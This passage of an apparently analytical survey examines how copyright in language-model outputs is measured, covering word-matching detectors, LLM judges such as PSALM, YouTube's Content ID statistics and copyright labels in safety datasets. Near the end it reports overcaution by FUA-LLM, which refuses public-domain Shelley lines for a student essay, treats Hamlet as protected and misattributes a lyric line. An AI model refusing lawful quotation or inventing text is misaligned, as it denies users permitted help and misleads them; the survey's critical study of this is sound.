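A high score also doesn't mean that the output could replace the original. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers might use such outputs to avoid paying for books. Cooper replies that their coverage figures describe scattered fragments, which a reader would need the book itself to put in order. Cooper also estimates that the experiments cost thousands of dollars, possibly tens of thousands. The Harry Potter text from Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closer to a substitute because it was in order and cost about $2.44 to produce, but it contained only three quarters of the novel, which few people would accept in place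 of the whole book.

A detector's score also doesn't depend on why the words were copied. The student's eight lines would score the same in an essay analysing them as on a karaoke screen, although the essay has a much better defence.

### What detectors miss

A clean result means only that the detector found nothing in its corpus similar enough to the output. The corpus may not include a verse from a little-known 1994 album, a paywalled article or a function from a company's private code. Adding more web pages won't necessarily help, since the full text of a book may not be on any of them. The best corpus for a developer to search would probably be the model's training data, which contains anything the model could have memorised.

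The program that Ahmed and colleagues used keeps its blocks in the same order as the book, so it can miss passages that a model reproduces out of sequence.

The detectors' failure to count paraphrase is a bigger gap. When GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar faces the Others in the snow with his sword raised. The character, the monsters and the fight all come from George R. R. Martin's book, but the near-verbatim recall was zero. Ahmed and colleagues saw thousands of words of similar text from all four systems and didn't count them as extraction. That is right for a study of memorised wording, but a court could still find that such a scene takes protected expression.

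A French version of the student's eight lines would share almost no words with the English original, so all of these word-matching methods would score it at or near zero unless the corpus included the same translation. But the songwriter's copyright generally covers translations too.

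## Automated judges of similarity and of exceptions

A bilingual reader would recognise the student's eight lines in a French translation, and a language model probably would too. A developer can therefore prompt a second model, which researchers call an LLM judge, to compare an output with a protected work and score the resemblance, even when the two share no words. In principle, the judge could also check whether a reply discusses the lines it quotes, credits the songwriter or makes fun of the song.

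How far to trust those answers depends on what the automated judge's developers checked them against. Its ratings of which stories are similar can match ordinary readers' ratings even when its conclusions about which ones infringe differ from a court's.

### Attempts from 2024

Early tools mainly looked for matching text. HarmBench, a 2024 collection of tests for harmful behaviour in language models, included requests for song lyrics and passages from books. A language model judged whether replies to most other requests had complied, but the copyright requests were checked by comparing hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of pieces of text. Software compared the hashes of the reply with those of the original, which can detect recited lyrics but not a plot retold in different words.

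For each novel in CopyBench, the benchmark with the boy-wizard stories, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 turn a study-guide summary into a list of about twenty events. A smaller model then checked which of those events a new story contained, and a story with more than five counted as copying. For characters, the software only looked for names, and the limit was three. The story with the Dursleys and Diagon Alley shared three events and five characters, so it counted as copying characters but not events. If the model had renamed every character, the story would not have counted as copying on either test.

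To check the event counts, Chen and colleagues had a person mark the events in 82 stories. The software found 87% of the events the person marked, but the person confirmed only 68% of the events the software reported. The software would therefore report about 128 events for every 100 the person marked. Chen and colleagues describe no similar check for characters.

The reader also checked only whether an event appeared in a story, not whether copyright could protect it. The Harry Potter list, for example, includes Harry living with neglectful relatives, as many fictional orphans do. Chen and colleagues say that nobody should draw legal conclusions from their experiments.

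Their results do show why a developer might want more than a word-matching filter. One method stops a model from repeating runs of words from protected books. It cut the rate of literal copying by Llama 3 70B from 10.5% to 0.6%, while the rate of event copying went from 6.9% to 7.2%.

In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) measured only literal copying. They asked seven chatbots for long passages from 20 copyrighted books and 20 in the public domain, and presumed that any match longer than 160 characters from a copyrighted book infringed. The number comes from Germany's law on upload platforms, which presumes that some shorter uses are lawful but doesn't imply that longer ones are unlawful. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this law doesn't cover language models, and they also write that EU copyright law sets no minimum length for infringement. Under their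 threshold, the student's 280 characters would count as a violation even if the essay met every condition for quotation.

Their software allowed for single-word changes, which produced 52.5% more matches than exact comparison. They reviewed the least certain matches by hand, and all were real reproductions. They also sorted by hand at least 260 outputs per model from each set of books, using categories such as refusal, invention and summary. They treated summaries as harmless because copyright doesn't protect ideas. That is too simple, at least in the United States, where Judge Stein allowed the novelists' claim over a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* to proceed.

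GPT-4 reproduced more than 40 times as much text from the public-domain books as from the copyrighted ones, so it had evidently learned some version of the distinction. But it sometimes gave the correct publication date of an old book and then wrongly claimed the book was still under copyright, which is a reason for caution about using a model to judge copyright.

### How PSALM scores a story

Scharrenberg and Sun published a much more ambitious system, PSALM, in June 2026. It compares two pieces of fiction under EU law using ten "evaluators". Six measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and world-building. The other four check whether the similarity can be excused as parody, pastiche, quotation or *scènes à faire*, the stock elements that any story of a given kind might contain.

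Each evaluator divides its question into smaller ones. For characters, the judge model compares six things: personality, development over the story, relationships, background, habits and role in the plot. It rates each on a five-level scale from "clearly different" to "near-identical". A final prompt gives the model the six results with their weights, and the model returns one overall verdict, which becomes a score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Scharrenberg and Sun call this structure a directed acyclic graph, meaning that results pass only forward, from the smaller answers to the verdict.

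This method has advantages over asking a model "does this infringe?", because a lawyer can read the prompts, see which answer led to a high score and object to a weight. Some of the weights make good legal sense. For example, detailed traits and relationships count for much more than a character's role, since any story may have a wise mentor.

The treatment of style is harder to defend. The writing-style evaluator compares features such as word length, sentence length and punctuation, and the judge is told to ignore what the words mean when it compares vocabulary. Two authors who both write short, plain sentences could therefore get a high score for stories about completely different things. Copyright can protect an author's particular sentences, but it doesn't protect the habit of writing short ones. Scharrenberg and Sun reply, in effect, that an author's originality can show in a distinctive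 way of expressing things. It can, but that doesn't give the author a right over every habit that helps to identify them.

They chose the weights themselves, drawing on case law and literary theory, and acknowledge that other scholars might choose differently. They didn't calibrate the weights against infringement decisions labelled by experts.

### Fifty pairs with known answers

To validate PSALM, Scharrenberg and Sun prepared 50 pairs of short passages, five for each evaluator, one at each level of the scale. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, scored every pair five times. Of the 250 scores, 211 matched the intended level, 26 were off by 0.2 and 13 were off by 0.3 or more. Scharrenberg and Sun count the first two groups as successes, for a success rate of 94.8%.

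In their main text, Scharrenberg and Sun attribute all 13 large errors to characters and pastiche. But their appendix lists two each for characters, pastiche and writing style, and one for each of the other seven evaluators. Characters and pastiche still have the largest average errors, but large errors occur in all ten evaluators.

At least 11 of the 13 large errors were on pairs at the second-highest level, which means "very similar" for the similarity evaluators and, for instance, a good parody for the defences. The judge scored 50 runs at that level, so it made a large error in at least 22% of them, always by scoring too low. The overall figure is much better because the judge made no large errors on the unrelated and near-identical pairs, which are easy to score.

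The appendix also lets readers work out individual scores. For the "very similar" pair of characters, the mean was 0.64 and the standard deviation 0.23, which only the scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 fit. So the same model, reading the same two passages five times, called the characters "very similar" three times and "somewhat different" once. The pastiche evaluator has the same mean and standard deviation at this level. A drop from 0.8 to 0.3 is two levels, although Scharrenberg and Sun say that large errors always involved neighbouring levels.

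Even a perfect result would have shown less than it seems to, because the answer key and the judge's instructions came from the same list of features. To make a "moderately similar" pair, the researchers kept half of the features on that list and changed the other half. Reviewers also had ambiguous pairs revised until they agreed on them, which made the test cleaner but removed the kind of case that people litigate.

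Scharrenberg and Sun call the results "evidence of measurement stability, not of legal validity", and say that the most pressing next step is to compare PSALM's scores with the judgements of copyright lawyers, literary scholars and judges. They also mention an earlier tool, AIStorySimilarity, whose scores for plot and character correlated with human annotations at 0.72 to 0.85. Those annotations concerned how similar the stories were, so they can't validate a legal verdict either, but they are at least independent of the software.

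GPT-5-nano was a cheap model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes at the "very similar" level. But using a stronger model still wouldn't show that the list of features or the weights are right.

### When a defence is a weighted score

The modules for exceptions have a more basic problem. PSALM splits the *Deckmyn* test for parody into five tasks: evocation of the original, noticeable difference from it, humour, mockery, and a fair balance between the two sides' interests. It gives the most weight to evocation and difference.

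Suppose, with invented numbers, that evocation and difference have weights of 30% each, humour and mockery 15% each, and fair balance 10%. Somebody writes a serious sequel to a famous novel. It clearly evokes the novel, tells a different story and contains nothing discriminatory, so it gets 10 out of 10 on those three tasks and 0 for humour and mockery:

0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 7

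The nearest level on the scale is 8, a good parody. A court would say the output isn't a parody, because it contains no humour or mockery. PSALM's judge model receives the weights before it produces a verdict, so its verdict might reflect this missing element rather than the arithmetic. But Scharrenberg and Sun accept that a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another, whereas in law one missing element can defeat the whole defence. They suggest that later versions could include strict conditions. A condition that the parody defence fails without humour or mockery would be easy to add.

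Something like this seems to have happened with quotation in their main experiment. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on about 500 passages from old Dutch books in modern translation. Afterwards it mostly recited the passages word for word, and its scores for quotation rose from near zero to between a third and a half of the maximum. Under the CJEU's test, a quotation has to enter into a dialogue with the work, but the model had been given nothing to discuss and added, at most, more story to the recited text. The evaluator probably gives a high weight to whether the text contains copied passages, so the copying itself counted towards the defence.

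The same recitation makes the trained model's style scores hard to interpret. They were close to 1, but an exact copy always has the same style as the original. Better evidence comes from a later step, in which the researchers trained the model to forget some of the books. Exact matches with those books disappeared, and the style scores fell to roughly 0.25 to 0.35, still above the averages of 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch for the same books before any of this training. PSALM may therefore be detecting a fairly small trace of the books that word matching misses.

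The pastiche module is already out of date. Scharrenberg and Sun based it on the Advocate General's opinion in the second *Pelham* case, and it gives credit for skilful imitation and for respecting the original without mockery. The Court's judgment of April 2026 also allows humorous or critical engagement and does not separately require skill. A retelling that attacks the politics of the original novel would lose marks under PSALM for a quality that the Court accepts. Once somebody notices that the law has changed, they can rewrite the prompts in an afternoon, which is easier than retraining a few thousand raters.

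PSALM also has no module for teaching or for the incidental inclusion of a work in something else. Its makers point out that it may therefore overstate the risk of a short extract in a lesson. It was designed for fiction, so it would need new evaluators for rhyme, metre and imagery before it could assess the student's song.

### Access and similarity as separate tests

An automated judge that compares two texts can't show that one came from the other. *The Access–Similarity Lens* (Saha, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests for access and similarity separately, as American courts do when they decide whether a defendant copied. However, it tests the model rather than a particular output.

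Their test for access works like a game. The AI company tosses a coin. On heads, it trains a model on data that includes the song or other works sharing its protected expression. On tails, it leaves all of those works out of the training data. The songwriter then examines the model and guesses how the coin landed. An accusation is good evidence only if the songwriter's method usually detects training on these works when it happened and seldom reports it when it didn't.

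A company can limit what any such method could detect by training with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that no small group of training items has much effect on the model. In simplified form, the guarantee is:

P(accuse, if trained on the song) ≤ e^ε × P(accuse, if not) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a method that falsely accuses 1% of the time can detect at most 2.7% of the cases in which the company did use the song, so it would be nearly useless as evidence.

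The guarantee must cover every item in the data that shares the song's protected expression. The lyrics of a hit song may appear on thousands of web pages, and protecting a group that large takes far more noise than protecting one page. Saha and colleagues note that this kind of privacy can make a model noticeably less useful, and they expect someone to find methods better suited to copyright.

To test for similarity, the songwriter tries to reconstruct the song from the model, and succeeds if the result is close enough to the original. The test takes account of what the songwriter already knew, because someone who starts with the full lyrics can "reconstruct" them without any model. Cooper made a similar objection to giving models plot summaries in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

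Saha and colleagues let whoever applies the test choose both the measure of similarity and the cut-off for what counts as close enough, and say that no single measure is likely to capture protected expression. If that person chooses edit distance, a perfect French translation of the song will count as a failed reconstruction. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, also leaves "close enough" undefined in an otherwise precise mathematical definition of copyright protection, and suggests that the opinion of a typical judge or jury could fill the gap.

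That division of labour is reasonable, but it means neither framework can replace the judge or the jury. Saha and colleagues also leave out fair use and market harm because, they say, most people in the field think no algorithm can settle them. Their tests could still give a court better evidence than a rater can about whether the model learned from the song.

### Trying the judge on decided cases

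One could test an LLM judge by giving it the two works from a real lawsuit and seeing whether it reaches the court's result. Yuan and colleagues did this with software that compares music. *Dissecting Judicial Reasoning in U.S. Copyright Damage Awards* (Lo and Lu, 2025) may be the closest work with language models, but it uses them to analyse how American judges reason about damages, which courts consider only after finding infringement.

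Anyone who runs such a test on infringement will have to account for the model remembering how courts ruled. A current model was almost certainly trained on text about "Down Under" and "Blurred Lines", so it could give the right answer without comparing the songs. Changing the names wouldn't help much if the model recognised the works. The safest cases would be ones that courts decided after the model's training ended, but there won't be many at any one time.

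The summary of facts in a judgment is also a poor test question, because the judge wrote it after deciding and may have left out facts that supported the other outcome. A fairer test would give the model the works and both sides' evidence. Its results would also have to include how often the model found infringement where the court didn't, since a model that always sided with the copyright owner could score well on a sample made up mostly of cases the owner won.

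### Content ID and its 2.5 billion claims

Since 2007, YouTube has run Content ID, a large-scale automated copyright system that compares uploaded videos with reference files supplied by rights holders. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues explain in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (2026) that, for music, Content ID first looks for a matching recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, so it can catch cover versions as well as copied tracks. The rights holder decides in advance whether to block matching videos, take their advertising revenue or only track them.

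TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest annual figures. The table adds the percentages of all claims and the estimate for disputes that uploaders won:

| Content ID in 2025 | Number | Share of all claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 | 100% |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 | 0.51% |
| Disputes that uploaders won | about 8.66 million | 0.35% |
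| Claims that only a court could still settle | 10,698 | 0.0004% |

Fewer than 1% of the claims in the last row led to a lawsuit, so at most about a hundred of the 2.5 billion claims reached a court.

Uploaders may leave a wrong claim undisputed because they haven't noticed it, don't know the law or don't think a dispute is worth the trouble, so the 0.51% dispute rate doesn't show that the system is 99.5% accurate. For over 90% of claims, rights holders chose to take the advertising revenue, which leaves the video online. An uploader whose video would earn nothing anyway has little reason to dispute such a claim.

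Others may be afraid to dispute a claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says creators fear losing their channel if they do. EFF has long criticized Content ID, but the figures for other tools also suggest that disputes depend on more than accuracy. Uploaders challenged 9.9% of the removals requested through YouTube's ordinary web form in 2025. Those requests may well contain more mistakes than Content ID claims, but uploaders also have more reason to object to a removal than to a loss of advertising revenue.

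Uploaders won 67.42% of disputes, but this doesn't mean that two thirds of all claims are wrong, because people presumably dispute the claims they think they can beat. A win also isn't a legal ruling. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) explains that the uploader wins if the rights holder releases the claim or fails to respond within 30 days, and loses if the rights holder upholds it. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a study of 29 disputes in which rights holders released 8 claims and let the other 21 expire. Some of those 21 claims may have been valid.

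Arnórsson and colleagues measured Content ID's error rate by uploading recordings and compositions of known copyright status to YouTube. In their preliminary draft of July 2026, they report that the matching was generally accurate, but that Content ID flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone. It also flagged about 90% of works from major labels but only around 50% of those from other labels.

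The unjustified flags often came from incomplete or unverified information about rights. For example, YouTube doesn't require rights holders to enter the date when a copyright expires, so the software can correctly recognise a tune but flag it after the copyright has expired, when anyone is free to use it. A company that checks chatbot replies against a library of books and songs would have the same problem if the library's copyright records were out of date.

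Even this audit doesn't measure what share of YouTube's claims are wrong, because that depends on how many uploads are lawful. Suppose Content ID flags 90% of infringing uploads and 50% of lawful ones. If 900 out of 1,000 uploads infringe, it makes 810 correct claims and 50 wrong ones, so about 6% of its claims are wrong. If only 500 infringe, it makes 450 correct claims and 250 wrong ones, so about 36% are wrong. An automated judge of chatbot replies would review a far higher share of lawful outputs than in either example, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce many more wrong flags than correct ones.

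### Filters and lawful uses

Those errors concern ownership, which is in principle a matter of record. According to Engadget's *YouTube says most disputed copyright claims are resolved in the uploader's favor*, YouTube acknowledged in its first transparency report that matching technology can't take into account the exceptions for fair use or fair dealing.

That limitation is a constitutional matter in EU law. Upload platforms must try to keep unlicensed works off their sites, which in practice often means using filters. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul this duty, arguing that it threatened freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (case C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the Court upheld the duty but held that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish unlawful from lawful content, and so could block lawful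 communications.

The Court also held that the law can't require platforms to block material if they would have to independently assess its content against the copyright exceptions to tell whether it is unlawful. A platform can comply without software that recognizes parody, by automatically blocking only plain infringements and leaving doubtful uploads online until a person has reviewed them. Germany's presumption for short extracts is one attempt to do this.

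The judgment is about upload platforms, so it doesn't directly govern what a chatbot company does with its own model's replies. But it raises a problem that a company could easily overlook if its only aim is to avoid lawsuits. A filter that stops every reply containing eight lines of a song will also stop the student's essay. Nobody can dispute the blocking of an essay that the chatbot never wrote, so the company wouldn't have even the imperfect evidence of mistaken blocking that YouTube gets from its dispute rate.

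### Giving the judge the missing facts

The case for automation is still fairly strong. Content ID made about 79 claims every second in 2025, which no workforce of raters could do. Software can also compare a reply with a song that the rater has never heard. It doesn't get tired, and anyone can inspect its instructions. It isn't perfectly consistent, as PSALM's five different readings of one pair showed, but a developer can run it several times to see how much its answers vary, which is expensive with lawyers.

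The usual objection to automated judges is that they are given only two texts, while the law also depends on purpose, licences and the market. This is true of PSALM, whose judge has to infer a quotation's purpose from the surrounding words and has no evidence about whether anybody would read the output instead of buying the book.

But some facts are missing only because nobody supplied them. An AI company knows what the user asked for, roughly where they are and whether they pay. It also knows its own licences better than any rater could. It could give all of this to an LLM judge, along with who wrote the song and when the copyright expires. Even then, neither the judge nor a lawyer reviewing the same reply would know whether the student later sells the essay, or what would happen to the market for lyrics if every chatbot quoted eight lines.

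More information helps only if the judge uses it correctly, and a developer can test that without waiting for new court cases. The developer could show the judge the same eight lines in an essay and on a karaoke screen, with and without a licence, and compare its verdicts with those of several copyright lawyers. The developer could also vary facts that shouldn't affect similarity but did change lay participants' ratings, such as whether the original took ten minutes or two months to make, or whether a person or an AI wrote the copy. A judge that is also swayed by these facts, or that gives the essay and the karaoke screen the same verdict for no good reason, isn't ready to decide anything beyond how similar two texts are.

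## Copyright labels in feedback data

Developers need labelled examples to train or test an automated judge or a reward model. The leading companies keep most of their labels private, but several research groups have published theirs, often with the instructions they gave to raters. Copyright usually has its own category, but the definitions are short, and none of those below mentions quotation, parody or fair use.

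### Three definitions and a dataset without one

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides safety labels for 265,000 question-answer pairs, using 19 categories of harm. Its "Copyright Issues" category covers "copying, distributing, or adapting unauthorized film, literary, music, and other content". Read literally, that includes every parody made without permission, such as 2 Live Crew's version of "Oh, Pretty Woman".

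The definition's examples are mainly about piracy by people. In the minor example, somebody downloads or shares a small amount of copyrighted material, and in the moderate one, a business faces a lawsuit over unlicensed software or music. Neither is much like a chatbot reproducing a novel. The minor example also doesn't fit the scheme's own definition of minor harm, which covers only legal conduct.

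Copyright has no severe level, and annotators may ignore a category if its harm is much less serious than the others in the same answer. An answer that explained how to hack a film studio and leak its unreleased films might therefore get a label for cybercrime but none for copyright.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 34,248 samples, built at Nvidia, whose 12 core categories don't include copyright. Annotators who saw a problem that no category covered could choose "Other", then pick from a list of further hazards or describe the problem in their own words. The researchers later sorted these answers into nine extra categories, including "Copyright/Trademark/Plagiarism".

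A missing copyright label in Aegis 2.0 is weak evidence that a text contains no copying, because the rater had to notice the copying and decide that it belonged under "Other". The category also combines copyright, trademark and plagiarism, so a model trained on this label can't learn to tell plagiarism from infringement.

The broadest definition is in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry non-profit MLCommons. The benchmark allows responses that describe infringement but not responses that "may violate the intellectual property rights of some party". The word "may" makes this definition broad, because almost any quotation from a recent work might violate somebody's rights.

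The benchmark's general guidance is more lenient. Raters should treat truly ambiguous content as benign, flag borderline cases for review, and generally give a chatbot the same leeway as a search engine when the information is common knowledge. The search engine comparison suits general facts about crime, but it could mislead a rater judging lyrics, which are easy to find online even though they are still under copyright. The guidance also makes an explicit exception for hateful material in an educational context, but not for quoting a song in one.

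The student's eight lines could get a different label under each scheme. They are a copyright issue under PKU-SafeRLHF's wording, probably a minor one. In Aegis 2.0, most raters would probably mark the essay safe because nothing prompts them to think about copyright. AILuminate's definition suggests a violation, but its advice on ambiguity weighs against that label.

The *WildGuard* (2024) dataset is another common source of training data for safety classifiers. According to the Aegis 2.0 paper by Ghosh and colleagues, WildGuard's training set records only whether something is harmful, without annotated categories. The paper's topic analysis found that lyrics and artwork feature more in WildGuard's data than in Aegis 2.0's. A classifier could therefore be trained on many examples about lyrics without any label showing whether copyright was the problem.

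### Who applied the labels

| Dataset or standard | Copyright category | Who labelled | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | "Copyright Issues" | 28 crowdworkers, with suggestions from GPT-4 | 82.3% to 88.2%, all categories together |
| Aegis 2.0 | "Copyright/Trademark/Plagiarism" | 12 annotators in the United States, plus language models for the responses | About 74%, all categories together |
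| WildGuard training set | No annotated categories | GPT-4 | No human labels to compare |
| AILuminate | "Intellectual Property" | Three raters for each sampled response | No figure by category |

None of these figures measures how often people agreed about copyright. The overall figures are a poor substitute because most of the other categories cover content such as threats, drugs and violence, which a rater can usually recognise from the text alone.

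The 82.3% agreement between crowdworkers and GPT-4 in PKU-SafeRLHF probably overstates how often they would have agreed independently, because the crowdworkers saw GPT-4's recommended label and analysis before they decided. Ji and colleagues also told annotators to set aside questions beyond their knowledge, such as those that need expertise in coding, finance, computer science or physics. The examples didn't include law, and a rater who thinks copyright is a matter of common sense would have no reason to set copyright questions aside.

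Eight of the twelve Aegis 2.0 annotators had backgrounds in creative writing, with specialisms including linguistics, photography and film, and the other four came from engineering. The creative backgrounds may have made the group more alert to copying than most people, but Fiesler's interviews with remixers suggest that creative people who deal with copyright all the time can still misunderstand the rules.

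Ghosh and colleagues report that their trained classifier named the right category of hazard up to 94% of the time. They tested it on an OpenAI dataset whose eight categories cover only sex, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier can recognise copyright problems.

AILuminate's raters decided only whether a response was unacceptable for any reason, and the benchmark assigns each violation to the category of the prompt. If a prompt asks for a singer's lyrics and the chatbot responds by defaming the singer, the response counts as an intellectual property violation. Even a separate agreement figure for intellectual property prompts would therefore partly reflect judgments about other hazards.

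### Labels that go out of date

Meta's Llama Guard models screen prompts and responses for unsafe content. According to the Llama Guard 3 model card, some categories, including intellectual property, may need up-to-date factual knowledge to assess fully. Meta recommends a more complex system for uses where these categories matter a lot.

Copyright labels in training data can go out of date. In the United States, the copyright in another year's worth of old books expires every 1 January, so a label that was correct in December can be wrong a month later. A publisher can also sign a licence with an AI company at any time. A classifier won't reflect either change unless somebody retrains it or gives it the new facts.

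Human raters can look things up if their instructions tell them to, but few of these instructions are public. In 2025, the magazine Inc. uncovered safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to rate outputs for chatbots such as Claude. Futurism's account of the guidelines covers medical advice, hate speech, sexual content and violence. It doesn't mention copyright, though the guidelines themselves might.

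The guidelines have a general rule against encouraging anything illegal, which Futurism calls vague because laws vary between countries. The rule would be especially hard to apply to a quotation that is legal in one country but not in another. Surge AI told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, although its last update was in July 2024.

### Fair use as a preference

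Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won’t*, made the most direct attempt to build fair use into feedback data. They wanted a model that offers a useful, lawful alternative when a request could lead to infringement, because many existing safeguards only refuse. In one example, a user asks for the first 100 words of a Harry Potter novel, and an earlier system called SHIELD responds by refusing to quote from a different book, *A Brief History of Time*.

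The researchers worked with ten intellectual property lawyers. They first collected 252 decisions from the US Copyright Office's Fair Use Index and trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on them. According to their introduction, they used only cases where the court found fair use, but their later description of the training data includes cases where the court rejected the defence and cases with mixed results. If the introduction is right, the model learned from a one-sided selection, since by Beebe's count American courts reject the defence more often than they accept it.

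Next, they chose nine kinds of risky request:

- new content with a similar plot
- alternative endings
- copies of code or algorithms
- fan fiction
- translations
- detailed summaries
- verbatim excerpts
- imitations of style that also borrow protected content
- compilations of several works

GPT-4o wrote example prompts for the lawyers to review, and a smaller model expanded these to 1,100 candidates of each kind. Automatic filtering and checks by the experts left 9,000 prompts. The model trained on court decisions and the ordinary version of Qwen each answered every prompt, which produced 18,000 responses, or 9,000 pairs.

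It isn't clear how much the lawyers influenced the labels. Sharma and colleagues write in one place that the lawyers crafted the preferred responses, and in another that the lawyers assessed every pair under the four fair use factors and determined which response was better. But according to the caption to their diagram of the process, the "chosen" response came from the model trained on court decisions and the "rejected" one came from the ordinary model. If the labels were always assigned this way, the lawyers' preferences had little effect on them.

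The lawyers could feasibly have judged all the pairs. An equal split would have given each lawyer 900 pairs, or about 28 hours of work at the speed of the lawyers who chose between answers for Yang and colleagues. The paper gives no figure for how often the lawyers agreed with each other about a pair.

For the final stage of training, the researchers used direct preference optimisation on the 9,000 pairs. They call the resulting model FUA-LLM, where FUA stands for "fair use aligned".

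They also proposed two metrics. Both use a helpfulness score H, from people or a language model, and a risk score R, which is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response infringes. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The first metric subtracts risk from helpfulness, with weights that the developer chooses:

Utility = αH − βR

The second, the compliance-aware harmonic mean (CAH), uses a safety score S = 1 − R:

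CAH = (1 + β²)HS / (β²S + H)

Here β is a separate setting that balances helpfulness and safety. With β = 1, a flat refusal with H = 0.1 and S = 1 scores about 0.18. A helpful recitation of somebody's lyrics, with H = 0.9 and S = 0.1, also scores 0.18, while a response with 0.8 on both scores 0.8. This improves on counting refusals, because a model can't get a good score by refusing everything.

However, both metrics depend on R, and therefore on a classifier that can recognise infringement. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers trained this classifier or whether they checked it against the lawyers' judgements. If the classifier treats every quotation as risky, a model that never quotes will look safer than it should.

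FUA-LLM raised Llama 3.1 8B's CAH score from 0.04 to 0.76, compared with 0.21 for SHIELD. Ten copyright experts rated FUA-LLM's responses 8.08 out of 10 on average, with the lowest ratings for verbatim excerpts (7.5). The ratings are encouraging, but the table includes none for the other systems, and the paper doesn't say whether the experts were the same ten lawyers who helped build the dataset.

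The abstract and conclusion also claim that the method reduced problematic outputs by up to 20%, but none of the tables shows this reduction. Without the underlying counts, a reader can't tell whether this means a relative fall of 20%, such as from 50 bad outputs in 100 to 40, or a fall of 20 percentage points, such as from 50 to 30.

Judging from the sample answers, the model seems to have learned caution more than fair use. It refuses to give a student the first stanza of Shelley's "Ode to the West Wind" for an essay on the grounds that the poem "enjoys strong copyright protection", although Shelley died in 1822. In another answer, it treats *Hamlet* as protected. In a third, it refuses to provide the chorus of Adele's "Someone Like You" for a letter to a friend, then attributes to it a line that isn't in the song.

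In practice, Sharma and colleagues plan to run two other steps before the model. One would flag prompts that might involve copyrighted works, and the other would search the web for each work's copyright status. The search might well have caught the mistake about Shelley, but they report no separate test of that step.

A search wouldn't settle which country's law applies. The lawyers worked only from section 107 of the US Copyright Act, and the paper leaves extending the method to other countries for future work. FUA-LLM's caution about quoting lyrics for a project on pop music is debatable even under American law. For a student in Dublin, the model would weigh the four American factors when it should check the conditions for quotation.

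### 555 flags, of which 60 are right

Even careful labels can mislead when infringement is rare. Suppose raters check 10,000 responses, of which 100 infringe. If they catch 60% of the infringing ones and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, they will flag 555 responses, of which only 60 infringe. The rates in this example are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

The raters correctly flag 60 responses and wrongly flag 495 (5% of 9,900), so only 11% of their 555 flags are right. They give the correct answer on 9,465 of the 10,000 responses, but a person who never flagged anything would get 9,900 right. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

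What a model learns from these labels depends on where the wrong flags fall. Ji and colleagues train a "cost model", which gives each response a score C for harmfulness. For a response with a known label, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −log σ(s × C), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here, s is +1 if the raters considered the response harmful and −1 if they didn't. The formula doesn't include the category, so a wrong copyright flag has the same effect as a correct flag on instructions for a bomb. If raters flag a certain kind of response with probability p, the average loss is lowest when C = log(p / (1 − p)).

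If the 495 wrong flags fell at random, they would do limited damage. A model with enough data to tell the two groups apart would give infringing responses a score of about 0.41 and all the others about −2.94, so it would rank them correctly even though most of the flags were wrong.

But raters are unlikely to make mistakes at random. They will probably flag responses that look like copying, such as credited quotations and famous old poems. Suppose 600 of the lawful responses contain a quotation and attract 450 of the wrong flags:

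| Kind of response | Number | Flags | Share flagged | Learned score C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Infringing | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Lawful quotation | 600 | 450 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Everything else | 9,300 | 45 | 0.5% | −5.33 |

The totals are the same as before, but the model now learns to score lawful quotation as worse than infringement. A chatbot trained to avoid high scores would stop quoting. It would also learn little about the 40 infringing responses that the raters missed. If those were mostly obscure songs and functions from other people's software, the chatbot could go on reproducing them.

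A single wrong flag can also reverse a preference. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) explains that PKU-SafeRLHF always ranks a response with no flags as safer than one with a flag in any category. If a rater wrongly flagged the student's eight lines, the version without lyrics would automatically rank as safer. The dataset ranks helpfulness separately, and the quotation could still count in the essay's favour there.

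Using several raters greatly reduces random mistakes. With three independent raters and a majority vote, as in AILuminate, the invented rates would give about 65 correct flags and 72 wrong ones, so 47% of flags would be correct instead of 11%. The vote can't correct a mistake that all three raters share.

A developer may accept wrong flags to miss fewer violations. MLCommons did this with the language models that score responses for AILuminate, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that these models wrongly flag many safe responses as a result. Most grades compare a chatbot with reference systems scored in the same way, so much of the error cancels out. But the top grade has a fixed limit of violations in 0.1% of responses, so with 1,000 intellectual property prompts, two wrong flags are enough to lose it.

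### Dividing the work

Software, raters and lawyers could share the work of finding the source, comparing the texts and applying the law. Some ways of sharing this work have been tested, though mostly outside copyright.

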